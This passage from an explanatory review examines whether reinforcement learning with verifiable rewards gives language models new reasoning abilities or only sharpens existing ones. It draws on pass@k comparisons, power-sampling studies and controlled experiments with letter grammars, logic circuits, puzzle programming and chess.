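Experimenters don't know p, and drawing only k answers gives a noisy result. So they draw a larger number n, count the c correct answers, and compute

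1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are right and we want pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers from the ten, and 56 of them miss both right ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent. Simply putting p = 0.2 into the earlier formula gives 49 per cent, and that shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n independent attempts are themselves k independent attempts.

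RL can make a model far better at pass@1 but worse at pass@256. For example, on a set of 100 problems, a base model might have a 2 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems and no chance of solving the other 10. After RL, it might have an 80 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 70 problems and no chance of solving the other 30.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | RL-trained model |
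|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| 16 | 24.9% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 89.5% | 70.0% |

RL made this model about thirty times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model catches up at 75 attempts and solves more problems beyond that. After RL, the model can no longer solve at least 20 problems that it could solve before.

Pass@k measures only whether a model can solve a problem within a given number of attempts. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1.2 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). With unlimited attempts, any model would solve every problem, because a transformer normally gives every possible text some probability, however small.

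### The base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. They used six mathematics tests, from school arithmetic to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and problems with pictures, using starting models that had already learned to follow instructions.

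The RL-trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

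The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely moved. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained 3.2 points at pass@1 and lost 4.4 at pass@256. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same problems and got pass@256 scores between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent, with three slightly above the base model. These experiments show that RL did not widen the range of solvable problems. Whether it narrows that range seems to depend on how long training lasts. In a small test of the newer Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found that RL raised pass@1, by 2.1 points, but that the base model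 solved more problems in 64 attempts.

Yue and colleagues then measured how predictable the RL-trained model's solutions were to the base model. They used perplexity, which is exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token)) for a text of T tokens and is low when a model assigns those tokens high probability. On two AIME problems, the RL-trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce these solutions.

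Distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k. This shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn abilities that its own RL training did not produce, as in the Ring-Zero experiment. But RL may still have helped create those abilities, since DeepSeek-R1 had gone through extensive RL.

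### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of hitting the right answer at least once. Models don't guess at random, but a base model could easily get some answers right by luck when sampled many times.

To check whether right answers came from lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind them on each model's hardest problems, those it got right less than 5 per cent of the time. On the school arithmetic test GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model. Luck therefore explains little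 of the GSM8K result, but six problems are too few to rule it out on AIME. In programming, where answers must pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works, the base model also overtook the RL-trained model as the number of samples grew.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. A smaller language model judged each chain several times, and the researchers read some of the rejected chains themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made from it using RL.

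The base model caught up again on ordinary pass@k, but the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models' scores came close together on MATH-500, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to training on math problems with whole-number answers, which would mean that the added ability was narrow.

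They also proved that a reward for the answer alone can favour sound reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and b the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the mean reward is sa + (1 − s)b. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's average scores are then

- (1 − s)(a − b)/σ for attempts with sound reasoning
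- −s(a − b)/σ for attempts with unsound reasoning.

If s = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning becomes more common whenever a is greater than b, even though the checker never evaluates the reasoning.

The proof assumes that s is above zero, because the method can only reinforce sound reasoning that the model sometimes produces, so it is compatible with the selection argument. The proof also allows unsound reasoning to persist. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the training questions correctly every time, but for the typical question only about 70 per cent of its right answers had sound reasoning. By then every answer in a group earned the same reward, so training could no longer correct the unsound reasoning that remained.

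The study's main weakness is that its judge is another language model. A model that learns to write tidier solutions might get more of its errors past such a judge, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their result could also mean that the judge misses errors in the trained model's reasoning. Their manual checks make this less likely but cover only a small share of the answers. Still, on hard problems with short answers, pass@k probably overstates what base models can do.

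### Training for longer

Another reply is that the RL-trained models had not trained long enough. In 2025 Nvidia researchers published ProRL, a method for running RL much longer on a wider range of tasks, and argued that it expands what a model can solve. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. To keep it exploring, they periodically replaced the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift.

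*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later tested the claim with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question. On a difficult graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts the starting model and the ProRL model both solved every question. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts shown. On a leg-counting task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40 per cent and the ProRL model only 30.

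Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. The gain and loss are closer as proportions, because the starting model had solved most of the questions. ProRL gained 5.7 per cent of the 841 unsolved questions and lost 6.8 per cent of the 2,563 solved ones. Some of these gains and losses will also be due to chance. Longer training thus seems to have led the model to solve some new questions and fail on some it used to solve.

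Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, another model trained with RL from a distilled one, solved more programming problems than its starting model even at large k. But Wu and colleagues tested it on a wider set of tasks and found 28 gains and 56 losses. These results can both be true if RL expands the range of problems a model can solve in its training domain and narrows it elsewhere.

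RL can raise pass@256 if the model first trains on a few worked solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the problems that each model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL. They ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Reward alone can't explain the gain, because the stronger model supplied the first correct solutions. The result suggests that RLVR stalls partly because the model never produces the solutions that need reinforcing.

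### Sharpening a model without rewards

If RL only concentrates a base model's probability on its better answers, which researchers call sharpening, then sharpening should be possible without RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sharpen base models directly. They targeted the power distribution, which gives an answer x a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

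Power sampling weights each beginning by where it leads, whereas the usual way of making a model less random sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins 40 per cent of its solutions with algebra and always continues them in the same way. It begins the other 60 per cent with a diagram and then splits evenly between three continuations, each with an overall probability of 20 per cent. With α = 2, power sampling weights algebra at 0.4² = 0.16 and the diagram at 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model starts with algebra 57 per cent of the time. Sharpening only the first choice weights algebra at 0.4² = 0.16 and the diagram at 0.6² = 0.36, so the model starts with algebra 31 per cent of the time.

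Computing the power distribution exactly would require summing over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes part of an answer, a program picks a random point in it, and the model rewrites everything after that point. The program then keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely each version is, and repeats the process many times. They report that this method, which needs no further training and no checker, nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on a programming test outside the GRPO model's training domain. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced their conclusion. It also reports that power sampling helped a GRPO-trained model less than it helped models without RL training, as expected if RL had already done some of the sharpening.

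Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, showed that such methods do not come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. They got most of the same gains by generating many answers in parallel and regularly discarding those to which the base model assigned lower probabilities. Their explanation is simpler than Karan and Du's, but it doesn't change the main point that a base model's own probabilities can help pick out better answers on problems of moderate difficulty.

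Power sampling failed on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to three base models. It raised MATH-500 scores by 2 to 4 points, while RL raised them by about 13. It brought no consistent gain on AIME 2024 and 2025, which they tested with two of the models.

A likely reason is that power sampling favours answers that are probable under the base model, whereas RL favours answers that are right. Talwar and colleagues give the standard result for the ideal case, in which training maximises the reward r minus β times the drift from the base model. The trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to p(x)e^(r(x)/β). If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β). Raising the chance of a right answer from 1 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by 396, from 1 to 99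 to 4 to 1, which takes a β of about 0.17. When the base model's most probable answer is wrong, power sampling usually makes the right answer rarer, while training on reward makes it more common.

For a problem in the training set, this formula describes pure selection, since it only reweights answers the base model could already give. But the models received no reward for their answers to the test problems, so to improve on those, a model must have learned something that carries over from one problem to another.

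### The choices that RL changes

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then generated solutions using both the base model and the RL-trained model. At each step, they compared the token each model rated most likely. If the tokens matched, the base model generated the next token as usual. If they differed, the researchers used the RL-trained model's choice.

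The RL-trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4 per cent. That rise was 90.5 per cent of the gain from RL (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 109). Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler changes to the base model.

| What wrote the solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with its own favourite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
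| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, with the RL-trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |

One opening word recovered 35 per cent of the gain from RL, so part of what RL taught was a good way to start. Inserting "Wait" by rule seriously hurt performance, which fits the earlier evidence that the word matters only when it responds to a mistake. In the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues analysed, three quarters of the token substitutions were ordinary changes of wording.

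RL may have taught the model a large number of small judgements about what to do next, each of which depends on the problem. These solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so even 4 per cent is roughly 250 choices in each, and every choice affects what the base model writes next. The method also has to run the whole RL-trained model at every step to find out which token to use.

This also weakens the argument from perplexity. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains 40 that the base model would each choose with probability 0.3. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so those 40 raise it by only about 5 per cent. But the base model would make all 40 choices only about once in 10²¹ attempts. It may reach the same answer in other ways, but low perplexity does not show that it would readily produce this solution.

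With 256 attempts, the base model and the RL-trained model each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, and the combination solved 67.5 per cent. The combination's lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. It seems that a model can keep most of the accuracy that RL brings without losing the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues add that these results do not prove that RL created solutions the base model could not have found.

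### Finishing, reliability and reach

Token limits complicate all these comparisons because a model that runs out of tokens before it answers scores zero, even if it was on the right track. Yang (2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*) separated this effect from other effects in 20 published RL-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These were trained from "thinking" models, which already wrote long solutions, so the study shows what RL adds at a later stage than in Yue and colleagues' main tests.

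Yang divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts. Two of these are finishing, the gain from completing more solutions within the token limit, and reliability, the gain from a larger share of finished solutions being right. Suppose a model finishes 60 per cent of its solutions and half of those are right, for a score of 30 per cent. After RL it finishes 90 per cent and 60 per cent of those are right, for a score of 54 per cent. Of the 24-point gain, finishing accounts for (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6, or 18 points, and reliability for 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 6 points.

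To calculate reach, Yang takes the RL-trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang then subtracts the starting model's score on problems that the RL-trained model finished eight times and got wrong every time, and averages the difference over the whole test. The subtraction matters because a model can fail eight times by chance on a problem it can sometimes solve.

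With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more solutions accounted for 82 per cent of the change. With the developers' training limits, most starting models already finished nearly all their solutions, and the gain was mainly in reliability. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, and five of these results held up. In most of the other cases, the starting model solved the problem with more attempts, the result was not stable, or the two answers differed only in form.

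Yang studied a sample of physics problems that the starting model solved only sometimes. A language model identified the step that made the RL-trained model's solution right and then, in a separate reading, looked for that step in the starting model's solutions. It found the step in all 26 cases. In 17 of them, the step appeared even in the starting model's wrong solutions, which failed to carry it through. This is some of the most direct evidence that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at using steps it can already produce.

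The definition of reach is strict, though, because it excludes any problem on which the starting model runs out of tokens even once in eight attempts. If Yang counted such problems as unsolved, the second ProRL model's reach at its training limit would rise to 6.7 points. Even with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems of this kind that RL-trained models had got right. Choosing an approach before the tokens run out is arguably part of reasoning too, and Yang grants that finishing and knowledge are not fully separable.

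### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Yue and colleagues' longest run took 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. In a conference talk on their paper, they reported the same pattern in models of up to 72 billion parameters and, in a preliminary test, in Magistral-medium, a 2025 model they described as close to the frontier. They restricted their conclusion to current methods and suggested that larger-scale RL, better exploration and tool use might overcome the limit.

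Some evidence already suggests that the pattern is not universal. In Ring-Zero's early "discovery" phase, RL widened the range of problems the model could solve, and on synthetic tasks RL has enabled models to solve problems that their base versions could not solve in many attempts. Outsiders can't check the strongest models, because pass@k comparisons need the model from before RL and the leading companies don't release it. The results from 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how much the largest RL runs can add.

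### Does going from 1 to 80 per cent count as a new ability?

A model that solves a kind of problem once in a hundred attempts can, in some sense, already solve it. But to use this ability, someone has to pick out the one right answer from a hundred. That is easy if a program can check the answers. Otherwise it is hard to tell which one is right, and taking the most common answer won't find it. With a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, one can ask once and usually get the right answer. The difference between the two models grows when each success depends on an earlier one, as in the twenty-step chain.

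RL gives models abilities they lacked, in the everyday sense of ability. We would not normally say that a pupil who gets one exam question in a hundred right knows the subject, even if their notes contain every method they needed. But the evidence mostly supports critics who say that reward only selects among reasoning steps the model already had. In these models, the steps usually came from pretraining or from a teacher, and RL taught the model when to use them and how to carry them through. Selection on this scale can still produce a model that solves unfamiliar competition problems four times out of five.

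All these tests measure success on new problems, though contamination may mean that some of the problems weren't new to the models. None of the tests changed a problem's wording or content to see whether the model could still solve it. Wen and colleagues checked whether the written steps were correct, but a model can write correct steps without using them to reach its answer. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing whether the written steps produce the answer. When they replaced a small share of the tokens the base model wrote, its accuracy nearly doubled. This shows that what a model writes affects its answer, but not that the answer follows from the reasoning as a reader would understand it.

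## Experiments in which everything the model saw before reward training is known

When a model solves a problem after RL that its base model failed a thousand times, its method may be new, or the base model may have learned it from the pretraining data but used it too rarely for it to show up in a thousand attempts. With an ordinary language model, nobody can tell which, because nobody can search trillions of tokens for a way of reasoning. A filter that matches words, like DeepSeek's, will miss a method that appears in different words or in a problem on another subject.

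To know everything a model saw before reward training, some researchers invent a small world, generate all the pretraining text from its rules, and train a model from scratch. Others start from an ordinary model and invent only the task. This takes less compute but is less conclusive, because the model may have already learned a similar method in its earlier training.

### Rewriting strings of letters

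In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer only on strings of letters. Their grammar has 20 letters, and each can expand into one or more strings of two to six letters. No two letters share a string, so each string can contract to only one letter. For example, dff can contract only to b.

To make the pretraining text, a program started from a random word, applied 5 to 50 random expansions and contractions, and wrote down the word before and after each one. The text contained legal steps in sequence, but no problems to solve and no cases of two steps merged into one.

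For RL, the program expanded a single letter several times and gave the model the resulting word. The model had to contract it back to the original letter, writing out every step. It earned a reward of 1 if it ended on the right letter and each step began with the word that the previous step had produced. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar, so the model could earn it with an illegal shortcut. The researchers knew every rule, so they could sort all the model's contractions into four types.

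| Type of contraction | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | dff → b | Applies one rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Merges two steps in sequence: ae → c turns bae into bc, then bc → a |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | Applies dff → b and ae → c at the same time |
| Spurious | Any other rewrite | No combination of rules allows it |

The model must write the whole word twice at every step, and it has only 256 tokens. Level 1 problems fit within this limit. Level 2 problems need one more primitive contraction than it allows, level 3 problems need two more, and so on up to level 5. A model that applies one rule at a time will run out of tokens on levels 2 to 5, however well it knows the rules.

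The model can stay within the limit by merging steps. Suppose the limit is three steps and, in another grammar of the same kind, the model has to turn bbimrgdg into b. If it applies one rule at a time, it writes bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → sqjg → b, which takes four steps. If it merges the last two steps into bbqjg → b, it finishes in three.

### Solutions the pretrained model never found

The problems used for RL came from levels 1 to 3. The test had 16 new problems at each of the five levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 14 of the 80, a pass@1024 of 17.5 per cent. Ten of the 14 were at level 1, where it needed no shortcut. It solved none of the problems at levels 4 and 5, in more than 32,000 attempts in total. After RL, the model could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on anything above level 3.

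At first, RL mainly made the model better at applying single rules. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered primitive contractions. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, most of the macros in the model's answers had already appeared in its answers at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing a stock of shortcuts rather than finding new ones by chance each time.

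Roitblat objected that RL has nothing like mutation to supply new actions. In this experiment, random sampling seems to have supplied them. A model that samples its output will sometimes skip a step by mistake. If the skip is legal, it can still lead to the right letter and earn a reward, which makes similar skips more common. Each macro is a sequence of rules the model already knew, but its pretraining text had never shown several rules carried out at once. Learning to do this let the model finish problems it couldn't finish before, though it discovered nothing new about the grammar.

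For RL to work, the model had to have seen contractions follow one another during pretraining, in addition to seeing the rules often. Whenever the program chose a random step, it gave contractions four times the weight of expansions, so the pretraining text often had several contractions in a row. When the researchers lowered this weight enough, RL never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. They then made a text with about as many contractions as one that had worked, but with fewer of them in a row. RL did about as badly with this text as it had with no extra weight on contractions.

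### Why RL beat imitation

In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes several answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains to imitate the rest. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this method with RL, using the same problems and rewards for both. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while RL kept improving. The gap was widest on the hardest problems.

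Imitation also led to many merged steps, but most of them were illegal. An answer can contain an illegal step and still end on the right letter, and imitation then copies the whole answer. GRPO, the RL method, learns from failed answers as well. Suppose n of G answers succeed, and some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside the safeguards that keep updates small, GRPO makes that step more or less common in proportion to

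√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

If two of four answers succeed, and an illegal step appears in one success and both failures, this comes to 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so the step becomes rarer. Imitation would have copied the step from the successful answer. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction, so RL's advantage seems to come from making better use of a few answers at a time.

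### The same test with logic circuits

A macro in the letter grammar is always the same string, so the model could have memorised a list of rewarded shortcuts. To check whether RL can teach a more general operation, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger, to simplify logic circuits.

A circuit is a series of gates, each of which computes "true" or "false" from its inputs. An XOR gate, written ⊕, gives "true" when its two inputs differ. B ⊕ B is therefore always false, and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A. Removing one gate at a time takes two steps, while a macro combines them into one. The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless symbols and taught the model what each gate did, using examples that removed one gate at a time. They then trained the model on reward with GRPO, with a limit of 128 tokens.

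Before RL, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but hardly any of the harder ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels. Each of these solutions contained only valid steps and used at least one macro.

| Shortcut (∧ is "and", ∨ is "or", ¬ is "not") | Did RL problems require it? | Correct uses on test circuits |
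|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model had learned an operation that does not depend on particular names. The skill also carried over to X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y), which simplifies in the same way, by removing a part whose value never changes, but not to (X ∧ Y) ∨ X, which simplifies for a different reason. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data presumably included Boolean algebra, so the circuit test is better evidence that learned shortcuts generalise than that they are new.

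### Programming puzzles in an invented language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, also used a pretrained model but chose a task it was very unlikely to have seen. In Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010, players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles. The language's instructions remove a colour from the front of the tape, choose a path according to that colour, and add a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

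Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward did not help, because every attempt failed. After RL with staged rewards, the model solved all of them.

In the first stage, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. Some failed programs therefore scored higher than others, which let the model start to learn. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with well under 1 per cent of programs fully correct. But those few correct programs were enough for the next stage, in which only a fully correct program earned a reward. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a jump after a long plateau "grokking".

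Neither partial credit nor the strict reward worked alone. Partial credit led to the first successes, and the strict reward then gave no credit for programs that were only nearly right. Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles required a similar method. Puzzles about matching patterns in the tape prepared the model well, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the tape as a binary number did not. On a harder family of puzzles, even partial credit never led to a fully correct program.

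The language was new, but programs that read symbols one at a time and branch on them are standard in computer science, so the model probably knew the general idea and learned to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. Even so, the jump from 0 to 100 per cent is hard to describe as an existing habit becoming more frequent.

### New combinations of known skills

Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied whether RL can teach a model to combine functions that transform strings. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles each letter. A model may get f(ab) = ba and g(ab) = aabb right but still fail on f(g(ab)) = bbaa. They found that RL could teach a model to handle nested functions, and concluded that models learn new skills in RL by combining old ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may already have learned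 how to nest functions.

Nesting functions also makes a problem longer, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned to combine skills or only to handle longer problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these two abilities using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts, the smallest model solved 68 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 per cent of six-number ones. In another run, they removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. Before RL, the model could write expressions of this form but hardly ever used them where they gave the right answer. After RL, it used them to solve such puzzles, though it had not trained on any.

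Some combinations remained hard, such as A/(B − C/D), where a model has to commit to dividing A before it has written the part in brackets. The smallest model was right 61 per cent of the time when it used a division pattern of this shape, compared with 88 per cent for patterns with two numbers on each side of the division sign. Park and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in formal mathematics. An RL-trained theorem prover put the harder part last in 29 per cent of its proofs, compared with 35 per cent of the proofs used to fine-tune it, though other aspects of its training could explain the difference.

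### Training on parts and on wholes

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that a model learned to combine two skills well through RL only if it had learned both beforehand. They wrote biographies of invented people and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to recall facts from some of them and to read facts from a text supplied with the question. The target questions required both skills. One might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The text names the editor, and the model has to recall who the partner is.

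| Fine-tuning before RL | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with new relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each skill separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| On combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Fine-tuning on combined questions gave high scores on familiar material but the lowest score on new relations. RL on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned both skills separately. A model that had learned only one skill generalised poorly after the same RL.

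Cheng and colleagues then let the models try each question up to 512 times. The model that had learned the skills separately never matched its RL-trained version. But when fine-tuning had already covered combined questions, the model matched its RL-trained version within about 32 attempts. This could help explain why the base models tested by Yue and colleagues overtook their RL-trained versions in mathematics. Web text contains many complete solutions to mathematics problems, so those models had probably seen the skills combined as well as separately.

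*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, with RL on series of operations, where the model was rewarded only for the final state. Training on single operations improved them but did not reliably transfer to series. Training on series mostly improved both, and a small test in which models called software tools showed the same pattern.

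This is partly because errors accumulate over a series of steps. He and colleagues proved an upper limit on the failure rate that holds even if mistakes are not independent. If a model makes a mistake in 2 per cent of single steps, the limit for a series of 30 steps is 30 × 2 = 60 per cent when the steps resemble those it practised. The limit is higher if the series leads to situations that the model rarely practised.

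Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, had more success training on parts. They invented notations for four algebraic systems, trained models on single operations, and tested them on two to five operations in a row. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 per cent became solvable at least one time in eight. They argue that RL improves only single steps, and that the ability to solve longer problems follows because the steps' success rates multiply, as in the twenty-step chain.

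The two results are compatible if models fail at long problems for different reasons. Several of Wang and colleagues' models were poor at single operations, so they had much to gain from practising those operations. On He and colleagues' hardest tasks, the models were already almost perfect at single operations. They failed when they had to keep several partial results and combine them later, which practice on single operations doesn't teach.

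### Chess: how much depends on pretraining

Chess is a richer setting in which researchers can still control all the training data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between people. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and applied RL on chess puzzles. No position appeared in both the pretraining games and the puzzles.

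Models that were better at predicting human moves before RL solved puzzles better after it. The rank correlation between prediction error and puzzle score was between −0.93 and −0.99, depending on the amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. A similar pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. So pretraining largely determined how much the models gained from RL. They may still have learned new skills during RL, since better pretraining could also make new skills easier to learn.

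On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5 per cent. Shen and colleagues call such moves nearly absent, but a model that chooses a move 4 per cent of the time has about an even chance of choosing it at least once in 16 attempts. This is a much looser standard than failure in all of 1,024 attempts. RL also reinforced wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why the larger models solved few additional puzzles in 16 attempts after RL, even as their single attempts improved.

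### A learned strategy that gives way to guessing

A model can learn a good strategy through RL and then stop using it when problems get harder. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, reversed Yuan and colleagues' task by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a string function and an output, and asking for several inputs that would produce that output. A model can solve this by working backwards through the code or by guessing inputs and checking them.

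After RL, the model scored about 90 per cent on functions it had not trained on, and worked backwards in 85 per cent of its answers. The same method still applies when the strings are longer or the functions change their length, but the model often failed on these problems. With longer strings, it worked backwards less than half the time, and in most of its failures it kept guessing until it ran out of tokens. On functions that change the length of a string, its accuracy fell to 6 per cent.

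Adding training problems with exactly one right answer nearly doubled the share of harder problems on which the model worked backwards, and greatly improved its accuracy. The added problems were neither harder nor closer to the test, so those factors don't explain the gains. Lowering the token limit during training from about 8,000 to 5,000 also made the model work backwards more often. Both changes probably made guessing less likely to earn a reward. However, when three quarters of the training problems had only one right answer, accuracy was lower than with an equal mix. The model worked backwards more often but made more mistakes in the steps.

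### When RL built something new

In the letter grammar, RL produced solutions that the pretrained model could not find in practice. The model had already learned the component rules and been trained on examples that applied them in succession. It could solve enough of the easier problems to earn rewards from the start, and 40 per cent of its training problems were too long to solve one rule at a time, so merging steps earned more reward. In Pang and Wang's original training, by contrast, guessing could still earn rewards, and the better strategy did not last on harder problems. The Manufactoria model solved no problems at first, so RL could not work without partial credit or practice on related puzzles.

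These experiments refute the strongest version of the selection argument, which says that RL can only increase the frequency of solutions the base model already finds. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which RL can build new procedures, but only from parts learned in earlier training. Even within that limit, RL could still produce useful methods, since many methods in mathematics and programming are combinations of familiar steps.

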